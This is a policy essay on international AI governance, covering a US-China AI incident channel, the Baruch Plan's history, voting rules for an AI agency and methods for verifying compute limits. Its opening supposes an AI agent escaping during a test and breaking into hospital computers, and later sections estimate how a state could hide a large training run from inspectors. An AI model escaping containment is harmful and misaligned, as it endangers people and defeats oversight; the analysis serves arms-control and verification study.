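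Suppose an AI agent belonging to a Chinese company escapes during a test and gets into the computers of several American hospitals. To American officials, this looks like an attack from China. A prompt warning from China, with technical details that help the hospitals shut the agent out, could prevent retaliation and perhaps save lives. But the company would have to tell its government, the government would have to admit the failure to a rival, and an American official would have to answer. Officials don't always answer, even in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

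A channel like this is a reasonable way to handle accidents that both governments want to contain. It wouldn't reveal a secret project, because a government that was cheating wouldn't use it. The summit also produced a promise of better crisis communication between the two militaries, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. Xinhua reported that, two days after the announcements, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue the AI dialogue while keeping the UN at the centre of global governance.

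### What happened in November

Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not offer to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

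Events around the meeting between Trump and Xi on 19 November did little to build trust. The United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about it on 16 November, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups, China News Service reported. The tighter American rules on renting computing power took effect on the day of the meeting. Measures that keep AI from spreading can make the countries they target less willing to cooperate.

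Trump and Xi's meeting lasted about an hour and was friendly, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), but they still disagreed about AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

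The main known result concerns weapons. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second statement is much narrower for anyone who builds drones, because it covers only major actions. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but Bessent's public account does not confirm it.

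It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held its November round. News reports of the summit mention no separate session, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected may have happened in private, or officials may have counted the presidents' conversation as the round. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December.

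The two governments also describe the danger differently. In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Xi talks about human control, and Chinese diplomats complain about being shut out of the technology. The two countries have still agreed to warn each other about accidents. Their deal is fairly good evidence that states can take a first step without agreeing on the danger, although it required almost nothing of either side.

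### Which step should come first?

When governments see no danger, it makes sense to start with evidence, because they will not hold back while racing looks better to them, however much they trust one another. But someone has to collect that evidence from companies and states that have reasons to hide it. A government can also accept the facts and conclude that it should race, as Stalin did.

States can make small deals before they agree on the danger. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng in an interview about farm trade that starting with something easy can build mutual trust.

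Keeping a promise builds more trust when the promise is hard to keep. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is reliable and would keep even a promise to stop racing. An unreliable rival would break that promise, but nine times out of ten it would keep an easy one, such as attending a dialogue. After the rival keeps one easy promise, the government should raise its estimate from 50% to only about 53%. The rival would have to keep seven to reach the two-thirds that the game requires without verification. Keeping one hard promise, which an unreliable rival would do only half the time, would raise the estimate to two-thirds at once. Promises to let foreign experts test a model before release, or to report an accident that nobody else had noticed, might count as hard.

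Verification research needs the least trust to begin, because each country can do much of it alone. Nuclear testing is an encouraging precedent. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions from a distance. The 1963 treaty banned the kinds of test that states could detect this way, but not underground ones, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. From 1976 an international group of experts spent two decades developing a seismic network, which governments then used for the comprehensive test ban of 1996. Good monitoring can't replace political will, and that treaty has still not entered into force, but without the monitoring governments would have had little to sign.

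Some history also supports waiting for a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. They moved that fast partly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on both subjects. A catastrophe may make governments willing to act, but it doesn't supply a treaty text, trained inspectors or a list of people to call. Waiting would also be reckless with AI if MIRI is right that the first serious loss of control could leave no later chance to act.

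Governments don't have to take these steps in a fixed order, and would lose time by trying to. The most useful work now is probably on verification and on getting the incident channel working, since both can begin while governments still disagree about how serious the danger is. Governments will need evidence of the danger before they make larger commitments, such as halting their best companies, and a working incident channel will not be enough to justify those.

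### The cost of delay and the risk of an empty body

Delay matters more for AI than it did for ozone. Governments took two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as MIRI's drafters assumed, a compute limit agreed after the same delay would have to be about 16 times lower to block the same abilities. A nine-year delay, like the one between the climate panel's founding and the Kyoto Protocol, would require a limit nearly 20,000 times lower. Developers would also have published many more model weights by then.

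This is a strong argument for starting early, but governments can also start with the wrong agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke, had no means of verification. Diplomats tried to add an inspection system from 1995, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectorate. It established a valuable rule against germ warfare, but it also let governments say for decades that they had dealt with the problem.

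The IAEA also began with weak powers, but its history is more encouraging. It had laboratories, technical staff and services that its members wanted, so it was ready to carry out the inspections when states agreed on the NPT. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. In 1997 the agency's Board approved a stronger model agreement that gave inspectors wider access.

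An early AI body would therefore be worth having if it had engineers and practical work from its first year, such as running the incident channel for countries outside the US-China deal and testing inspection methods in volunteers' data centres. A secretariat that only organised summits would be worse than waiting a year or two, because governments could cite it as a reason not to do more.

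## What sovereignty would states give up, and to whom?

How much sovereignty states would give up depends on the agency's powers. Members might have to do anything from filling in a form to letting foreigners shut down their most valuable company. An agency that ran an incident channel and tested inspection methods on volunteers would take almost no authority from its members, while one that could stop a training run would take a great deal.

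### Six powers, from mild to severe

| Power | What a state would no longer decide alone | What a distrustful government might see in it |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring reports | What it keeps secret | A list of targets for a rival's spies |
| Setting standards | The content of its safety laws | Rules that suit another country's companies |
| Inspecting sites | Who may enter its territory | Legal espionage |
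| Licensing development | What its companies and armed forces may build | A way to delay competitors |
| Ordering a halt | Whether an existing project may continue | Economic sabotage |
| Punishing | Whether others may use sanctions or force against it | A pretext for attack |

The Call for Control includes only powers near the top of this table, since its institution could not license or stop anything. Under the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, national regulators would issue licences and states would punish violations through their own trade laws. OpenAI's 2023 proposal goes as far as restricting deployment, and the MIRI draft of November 2025 includes all six powers.

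The severity of these powers would rank differently from country to country. Kenya has no frontier developer, so an international licensing system would affect it little today, while trade sanctions could hurt it badly. The United States could survive most sanctions but would lose heavily if an agency delayed its leading companies. Even reporting, the mildest power, matters more to the countries leading in AI, because rivals could use a register of large training runs to learn how fast they are moving and where their data centres are.

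### A plan to put atomic energy under one owner

Governments have seriously discussed handing all six powers to an international body once before. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee on the control of atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

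The consultants doubted that inspection would be enough. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, so an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity itself, from the mines to the reactors that make plutonium. A country that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules whatever its reasons, and other countries would have an early warning. Governments could still run power stations and research reactors under licence.

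The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the consultants hoped this would reassure states about joining, since no country would hold all the plants if the scheme broke down.

The division between safe and dangerous activities relied partly on "denaturing", or mixing reactor fuel with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and nobody has made it work reliably since. An AI agency would face a similar difficulty if it let countries keep open-weight models that are safe only because of restrictions users can remove.

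The consultants did not say how to punish a country that seized a plant. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the report. He reduced the authority's role in mining, which benefited private companies, and added penalties.

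Baruch presented the result on 14 June 1946 in a speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The authority would own or manage all dangerous activities, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries that broke the agreement would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto such punishment, so Baruch wanted an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He argued there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months.

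The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place, but Baruch gave no date for this.

### The Soviet Union wanted the ban first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*. When critics objected that each country would be punishing itself, Gromyko replied that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, as Papers Past's *ATOMIC ENERGY* reports. But his proposal kept the veto, so the Soviet Union could block those sanctions.

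Neither government could easily accept the order of steps in the other's plan. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The authority in Baruch's plan would have started by surveying uranium supplies, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the Americans kept their bombs.

Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, explained the Soviet objection in a letter to Truman that July. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" in the negotiations: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said the United States wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

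In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the plan at the UN as a way to keep the American monopoly. In his private cables to Stalin, he was more concerned with how the Soviet position looked. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that a scientific adviser had warned that the position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov suggested adding permanent international inspection within the Security Council system to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed two days later.

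The Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In February 1947 Gromyko told the Council that the American proposals were "one-sided" and that holding up a ban for them had already wasted eight months, according to the record of its *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947). By the middle of that year even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

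### Was the design or the politics to blame?

Baruch's attack on the veto was probably the least important part of the dispute, though it attracted the most attention. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, and a veto in the Security Council could not stop them. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms. Baruch had told the American public that ending the veto was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

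Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin was already racing to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to catch up. American officials who believed him saw little reason to trade away their lead.

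Better drafting and clearer policy would therefore probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have needed very different circumstances to succeed, such as equal military power or less conflict over Europe and Asia. They acknowledge that one episode can't prove much and that historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The Molotov cables support their conclusion, since Stalin accepted inspection on paper only after an adviser warned about how leaving it out looked.

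The order of steps was a design problem as well as a political one, and it would have been hard to settle even between friendlier governments. The United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so any sequence would have left one of them exposed for a time. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet programme.

An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Suppose the United States proposed that every country first declare its chips, then accept limits on training, and that American companies hand over their most advanced models only at the end. China would reveal how well it had coped with American export controls and get nothing in return for years. If China instead proposed that everyone delete their most capable models within three months and discuss inspectors later, the United States would object, as it did in 1946,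 to giving up its advantage before inspections were in place.

The two countries are more evenly matched in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons, so they could exchange concessions of similar value at each stage. This is an advantage, but Hatz cites research suggesting that races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

After the Baruch Plan failed, some Americans proposed imposing it. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the plan. The US government did not adopt the idea. A country that already fears domination is likely to see such a threat as proof that its fear is justified, which is a weakness of both Eliot's ultimatum and MIRI's "verification at gunpoint."

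### Reviving the plan for AI

Guerreschi, who campaigns for a strong global AI authority, proposes in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* to revive the Baruch Plan for AI without letting a veto block it. He models the process on the US Constitution, which was drafted by a convention in 1787 and took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. A few countries would start an assembly and others would join, with more votes for richer, more populous and more powerful states. The process would aim for approval by all five permanent members of the Security Council but could start without it.

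This would make a treaty easier to write but not effective, because an assembly without the United States and China would have no authority over most frontier developers. The American precedent also involved economic pressure. Rhode Island, the last of the thirteen states to ratify the Constitution, did so in 1790, days after the US Senate voted to cut off trade with it. An AI assembly could not put similar pressure on a superpower.

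Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The IAEA grew out of such partial measures. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the plan's failure as evidence that states resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity, and recommends making it politically easier for them to do so. It calls the loss of power in arms control largely symbolic, but a government that let an agency halt its best AI company would lose money and perhaps military strength as well as prestige.

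### The NPT's two classes of state

The NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed partly because it required much less of the strongest states. The five countries it allowed to keep their nuclear weapons are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so they can veto any punishment for breaking nuclear rules.

Indian officials have called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid", and India has never joined the treaty. Many countries that did join make the milder complaint that an inequality they accepted as temporary has become permanent. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so they can no longer make each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

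Most countries have still stayed in the NPT. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours don't have them either, and it would gain little by starting a race it might lose. According to work that Hatz reviews, the superpowers agreed to the treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

An AI treaty would create a similar two-class system if it let today's leading developers continue and barred newcomers. Controls on chips could have the same effect, without naming anyone, by leaving only a few countries with advanced hardware. Hatz notes that critics say plans that rely on a "club" of technologically advanced states would create this divide.

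The inequality would probably cause more resentment than it does with nuclear weapons. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have a modern economy. Frontier AI is useful to almost every industry, so a country that promised not to develop it would have to buy it from the countries that could.

### What countries without frontier AI would want

The most obvious thing to offer states in return for that promise is reliable access to the models that others build. A discount would not be enough if the supplier's government could end the service, as the US government did with Anthropic's best models in June 2026. The treaty could reduce this risk by guaranteeing access, perhaps through data centres in several regions, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal authority would have spread its nuclear plants around the world.

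These countries would also have reason to ask for compensation when a foreign AI agent damages their computer systems, since they would bear some of the risk while others earned most of the profit. They might well demand limits on the leaders in AI too, with a deadline, because the NPT's promise of disarmament talks had no deadline and achieved little.

"Chips for Peace", a proposal by O'Keefe that Hatz describes, combines three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. The restrictions would be easier to defend if members kept the other two commitments.

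The Call for Control offers much less. Its signatories want to manage the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", according to the text on the Finnish president's website. They could achieve that even if the gap stayed as wide as it is now. They specifically ask that every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This would help a Kenyan ministry find out whether a model was dangerous, but it would not give the ministry any right to use the model. The NPT, by contrast, recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

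Kenya and South Africa signed the Call anyway, probably because it imposes no restrictions on them. If a later treaty limited their access to chips or models, they would have a strong case for asking for more.

### Who would have the votes?

Governments would hand these powers to whoever controlled the agency's decisions, so the voting rules matter as much as the list of powers. Four arrangements are possible.

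| Rule | Who could block action | Who would probably refuse to join |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | A third of the members, if decisions need two-thirds | The United States and China |
| Weighted votes | Any state or group with enough of the votes | Whichever great power the formula leaves exposed |
| A council with vetoes | Each country with a veto | Some large countries without one, perhaps India |
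| A US-China core | Either of the two | States that distrust both, or want a say over their own companies |

If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote, 129 of them would make a two-thirds majority. Those 129 could all be countries without a frontier developer, and they could order a company in California or Hangzhou to stop work without giving up anything themselves. Equal voting is fair in one sense, since everyone would suffer from a catastrophe, but neither the United States nor China would accept it for anything beyond reports and standards.

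Weighted votes look like a compromise. The International Monetary Fund gives richer members more votes, and because its biggest decisions need 85% of the vote, the United States can block them with its share of about a sixth. Weighting is harder to apply to AI, as an invented example shows. The first column of numbers allocates votes by computing power, the second allocates them roughly by population, and the third averages the two.

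| | Computing power | Population | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 4% | 27% |
| China | 20% | 17% | 18.5% |
| India | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 28% | 61% | 44.5% |

Suppose decisions need two-thirds of the votes. If votes are allocated by computing power, the United States can block any decision alone, but China cannot. If they are allocated by population, neither can. Under an average of the two, the rest of the world could still outvote either country. Raising the requirement to 85% would give both countries a veto, but not India. A formula acceptable to the United States and China would probably end up close to the other two arrangements in the table.

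An international body can still be useful against countries that hold vetoes, as long as the vetoes don't cover everything. It seems to follow from Wallace's argument that a veto over punishment does limited harm, since governments can still act on their own. A veto over inspections does more harm, because it can prevent anyone from learning about a violation. The IAEA separates the two fairly well. In February 2006 its Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and no single country could have stopped it. Sanctions then needed the consent of the Council's five permanent members. Under MIRI's November draft, by contrast, the United States or China can block an inspection, but any member can attack.

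A US-China core would be the quickest to set up and would include the states whose consent matters most. But other countries would be accepting rules that two rivals had written. The NPT began similarly, when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then won stronger language on peaceful technology and a commitment to disarmament talks. An AI agreement could follow the same course if the United States and China left room for others to bargain, but those two governments would have to agree first.

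The most promising arrangement is probably a council that can order inspections and publish the findings by majority vote, but can order a halt only with the consent of both the United States and China. The council would be much weaker than the authority Baruch proposed. A government that broke the rules could refuse to stop, but it could not easily keep the violation secret.

### When strong states accept limits

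Baruch told an audience in October 1946 that every treaty takes away some sovereignty, and that countries sign freely because they expect to benefit. This is the best reply to the claim that no state would submit to an AI agency. Argentina and Brazil, which had run rival nuclear programmes, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities. Under a 1987 treaty eliminating a class of missiles, the United States let Soviet inspectors live beside a factory in Utah for years, and American inspectors lived beside a Soviet plant.

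In each of these cases the other side gave up something similar. Each government could leave if the bargain stopped working, as the United States left the missile treaty in 2019. The strongest states have accepted limits when they were vulnerable to someone they could not otherwise control. In 1946 most American officials did not feel vulnerable, because they expected their atomic monopoly to last.

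Nuclear weapons also made it easier for strong states to accept limits later. Once a country has enough missiles to retaliate after any attack, more missiles add little to its security, so it loses little by agreeing to a ceiling. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which making AI more powerful would stop being useful. A country that agreed to a limit on AI might be giving up advantages that kept growing, and would want much more in return.

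A government that feared losing control of its own AI might still accept a limit that also bound its rivals. But one that trusts its companies to keep control, and expects to stay ahead, has little reason to give an agency anything beyond reports. That expectation can be wrong, as when Groves overestimated the American lead in nuclear weapons by some sixteen years. By the time his colleagues found out, the Soviet Union had its own bomb, so an agreement to give up such weapons would have had to include Soviet disarmament.

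## Can compliance be checked between states that distrust each other?

The more two rival governments could find out for themselves about each other's AI development, the less they would have to trust each other before holding back. American officials learned of the first Soviet nuclear test without relying on Moscow, because a weather plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive dust five days later. Training an AI model releases no such dust, but it takes chips, electricity and skilled people, and inspectors could look for all of these.

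*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the data centres they know about are doing what their owners declared, and that there are no large ones they don't know about. A host government can help with the first task by letting inspectors in, but the second has to succeed even when the government is hiding something.

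### What each method shows

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list dozens of verification methods and estimate how long each would take to design and set up. They assume that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have little confidence in most of the estimates.

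| Method | What it shows | Time to set up | What the host reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy monitoring | Sites that could be large data centres | Under a year for satellites | Very little |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Under a year | Purchases and locations |
| Location checks over the internet | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years | Approximate locations |
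| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Could begin at once | The inside of its data centres |
| Records of what chips computed, with spot checks | Whether a declared computation really took place | Records under a year, spot checks 1–5 years | Code, data and model weights, unless special equipment protects them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Under a year | Whatever its staff know |

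Satellites can spot a data centre under construction. Infrared cameras can help pick out one in use, because its temperature may barely change between day and night. Neither method can tell AI chips from ordinary servers. But governments can use both without anyone's permission, and nuclear treaties from 1972 onwards barred the parties from interfering with each other's use of such monitoring.

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each one as it leaves the factory. A registry of older chips would have to begin with what owners declare, since nobody has kept a central record of the millions already sold. Future chips could also help prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers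 a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a government from faking the answer.

On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the registry and install cameras to check that none left the building. They could also limit a data centre's ability to train large models by restricting how its chips are connected. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a few dozen to a few hundred can run a finished one. If chips were grouped in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones between them, the data centre could still answer users' written questions but could not efficiently train a large model. Inspectors would examine the cables and network equipment but not the code, so they would not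 learn what the data centre was doing. The restriction might stop working as researchers get better at training over slow connections, and it would hamper permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as video.

Inspectors need records to find out what chips computed. A developer would save snapshots of its model at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen segments of the training run and compare the results. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 10% of them. Inspectors who repeated 30 segments would hit at least one false segment about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), using 3% of the original computing power. This assumes they can always recognise a false segment, and researchers are still working on tests for that.

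People may be the best source of information about secret projects. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview a facility's staff. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported financial wrongdoing, and suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family as well. How well interviews and whistleblowing work depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal or frightened they are. Both will work less well as AI takes over research, because fewer people will need to know.

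Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent layers of verification, so that a violator would have to evade all of them. To use invented numbers, if each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would catch it 88% of the time. But if each layer also raised a false alarm at 2% of sites a year, a system covering 500 data centres would wrongly flag about 57 of them annually. Governments that distrust each other would have to judge whether each alarm, more than one a week, pointed to a real violation.

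In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work could provide some assurance of compliance with little preparation. They expected that a determined state could get around checks built into chips, or attached to them, until engineers made substantial progress. Those methods were still immature a year later, when Scher wrote that significant research and development is needed before anyone can check how chips are used.

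### A 40-megawatt training run

Suppose a government has promised not to allow very large training runs and secretly wants one of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its chips each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. The government could use 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes.

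This would be hard to hide in one place. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. There are surely more now, but intelligence agencies could still examine them one by one. The chips would also cost about $900 million at 2025 H100 prices, and an order of that size would stand out in a registry. To finish in a month, before anyone noticed, the government would need about 97,000 chips and 135 megawatts, which would make the site even easier to find.

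If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same model tenfold, the run would take 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2,900 chips for 100 days, and draw about 4 megawatts. There are probably thousands of data centres that size, and most have nothing to do with AI. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's treaty drafters assumed, a tenfold cut would take just over two years. Chips also do more computing per unit of electricity each year, and Scher and Thiergart cite a rate of about 1.6-fold. Together, these trends would cut the power needed for a given ability nearly fivefold a year. A run that drew 40 megawatts today would draw about 8 next year and less than 2 the year after.

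A government could also spread the original run over several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical for a state willing to pay somewhat more. This is their main reason for tracking chips from the factory, since a registry would show that 29,000 chips were missing, wherever they had gone.

In a large declared data centre, the same 29,000 chips might legally spend their time serving customers. If the owner proved what the chips did for 95% of a 100-day period, the other 5% would still be enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the ceiling in MIRI's drafts. To rule out a run at that ceiling, the owner would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time. Even honest records may not be that exact, because developers often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might really use 1.5 × 10²⁵.

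### Inspections can expose secrets

Governments have the most reason to refuse the inspections that would most reassure a rival. An inspector who checks a training run by repeating part of it needs the code, the data and a snapshot of the model, which are most of what a spy would want to steal. A data centre may also be running models for the armed forces, and an inspector's notes on its location and power supply would help someone planning to bomb it.

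Governments have good grounds to suspect inspectors of spying. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq had called the inspectors spies and could now say it had been right.

Scher and Thiergart emphasise that the more access governments give inspectors, the less verification depends on new technology. Governments could verify a great deal now if they let foreign inspectors read all their code, but keeping the code secret requires equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet. Governments can limit what inspectors learn in three main ways.

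Managed access is the oldest of these methods. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and switch off computer screens, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. This would work for counting chips, since an inspector can read serial numbers with the screens off. Companies and governments could make it easier by building AI data centres away from military bases. But managed access does little for an inspector who needs to know what the chips are computing, because the inspector would need to see the same information the host wants to protect.

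Another remedy is a device that both sides trust. The host worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. Nuclear experts have suggested that the two sides prepare several identical copies and let the inspector pick at random which to use and which to take apart. For AI, one such device would be a small, secure computing centre that repeats parts of a training run and reports only whether they match. Another would sit beside each AI chip in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers might develop a simple version in one to two years and fit it to existing chips in about another year.

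*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips, so that inspectors could later check whether the operator had run anything undeclared. As of June 2026, the gateway was a schematic design. Inspectors would need other methods to show from the recordings that the computations followed the rules.

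The third remedy is a test that gives only a yes or no. Inspectors used a similar test under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads, while the permitted SS-25 looked similar from outside but carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how experts built equipment that told the missile types apart by their neutrons, with little disruption to the host. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA went further and worked on a detector that would examine a container of plutonium and show only a green or red light, but no treaty ever used it.

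An AI version might run an agreed test inside a sealed part of a chip. It could confirm that the tested model was the one customers used and report only whether the model passed, without showing the weights to the inspector or the test questions to the developer. Scher and Thiergart consider much of this solved in theory. Nvidia's H100 already has a sealed mode, but in 2024 it worked only on single chips and wasn't designed to withstand a government with physical access to the hardware. A more basic obstacle is that current tests can't certify that an AI model is safe, whoever runs them, whereas the missile inspectors could find out what they needed to know by measuring neutrons.

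### Research is harder to check than computation

Inspectors can check a limit on computing by measuring how much is used, but to enforce a limit on research, they have to judge what an experiment is for. Two small computations might look the same from outside even if one tests a medical model and the other tests a forbidden way to make AI more capable.

Research experiments are also much smaller. Scher cites a study that found researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Eight of the chips in the earlier example would do that much work in under four days and draw about 11 kilowatts, similar to a home electric car charger and too little for satellites to detect.

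Scher lists 28 measures that might help check compliance. For secret projects, he favours whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Known AI companies could have resident inspectors, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI system could screen the companies' code and report only suspected violations. This would keep trade secrets from the inspectors, but somebody would have to prove that the system received all the code and that nobody could fool it.

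His best idea is probably to inspect training runs on large, declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret group could invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit, so inspectors might catch the group when it tried to use the algorithm. This would fail if the algorithm were so efficient that a small hidden cluster was enough.

Automation could make the search even harder, because a secret project would still need chips but would no longer need experts. One advantage, Scher notes, is that people would object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of scientists.

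### Violations that inspectors missed

Inspectors have mostly been good at checking what governments declared but poor at discovering what they hid. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and accounted for its declared uranium, while Iraq secretly worked on enrichment, partly in other buildings there.

Iranian whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA had known nothing about. The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor.

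The OPCW's record is similar. In September 2017 it confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility.

In these cases the evidence came from insiders, foreign intelligence, a war or a crime. An AI body could expect its evidence to come from similar sources, which supports Scher's preference for whistleblowers and intelligence. It would have one advantage over the IAEA, because inspectors could count new chips at the factory before anyone could hide them. This would not help with chips sold before the counting began.

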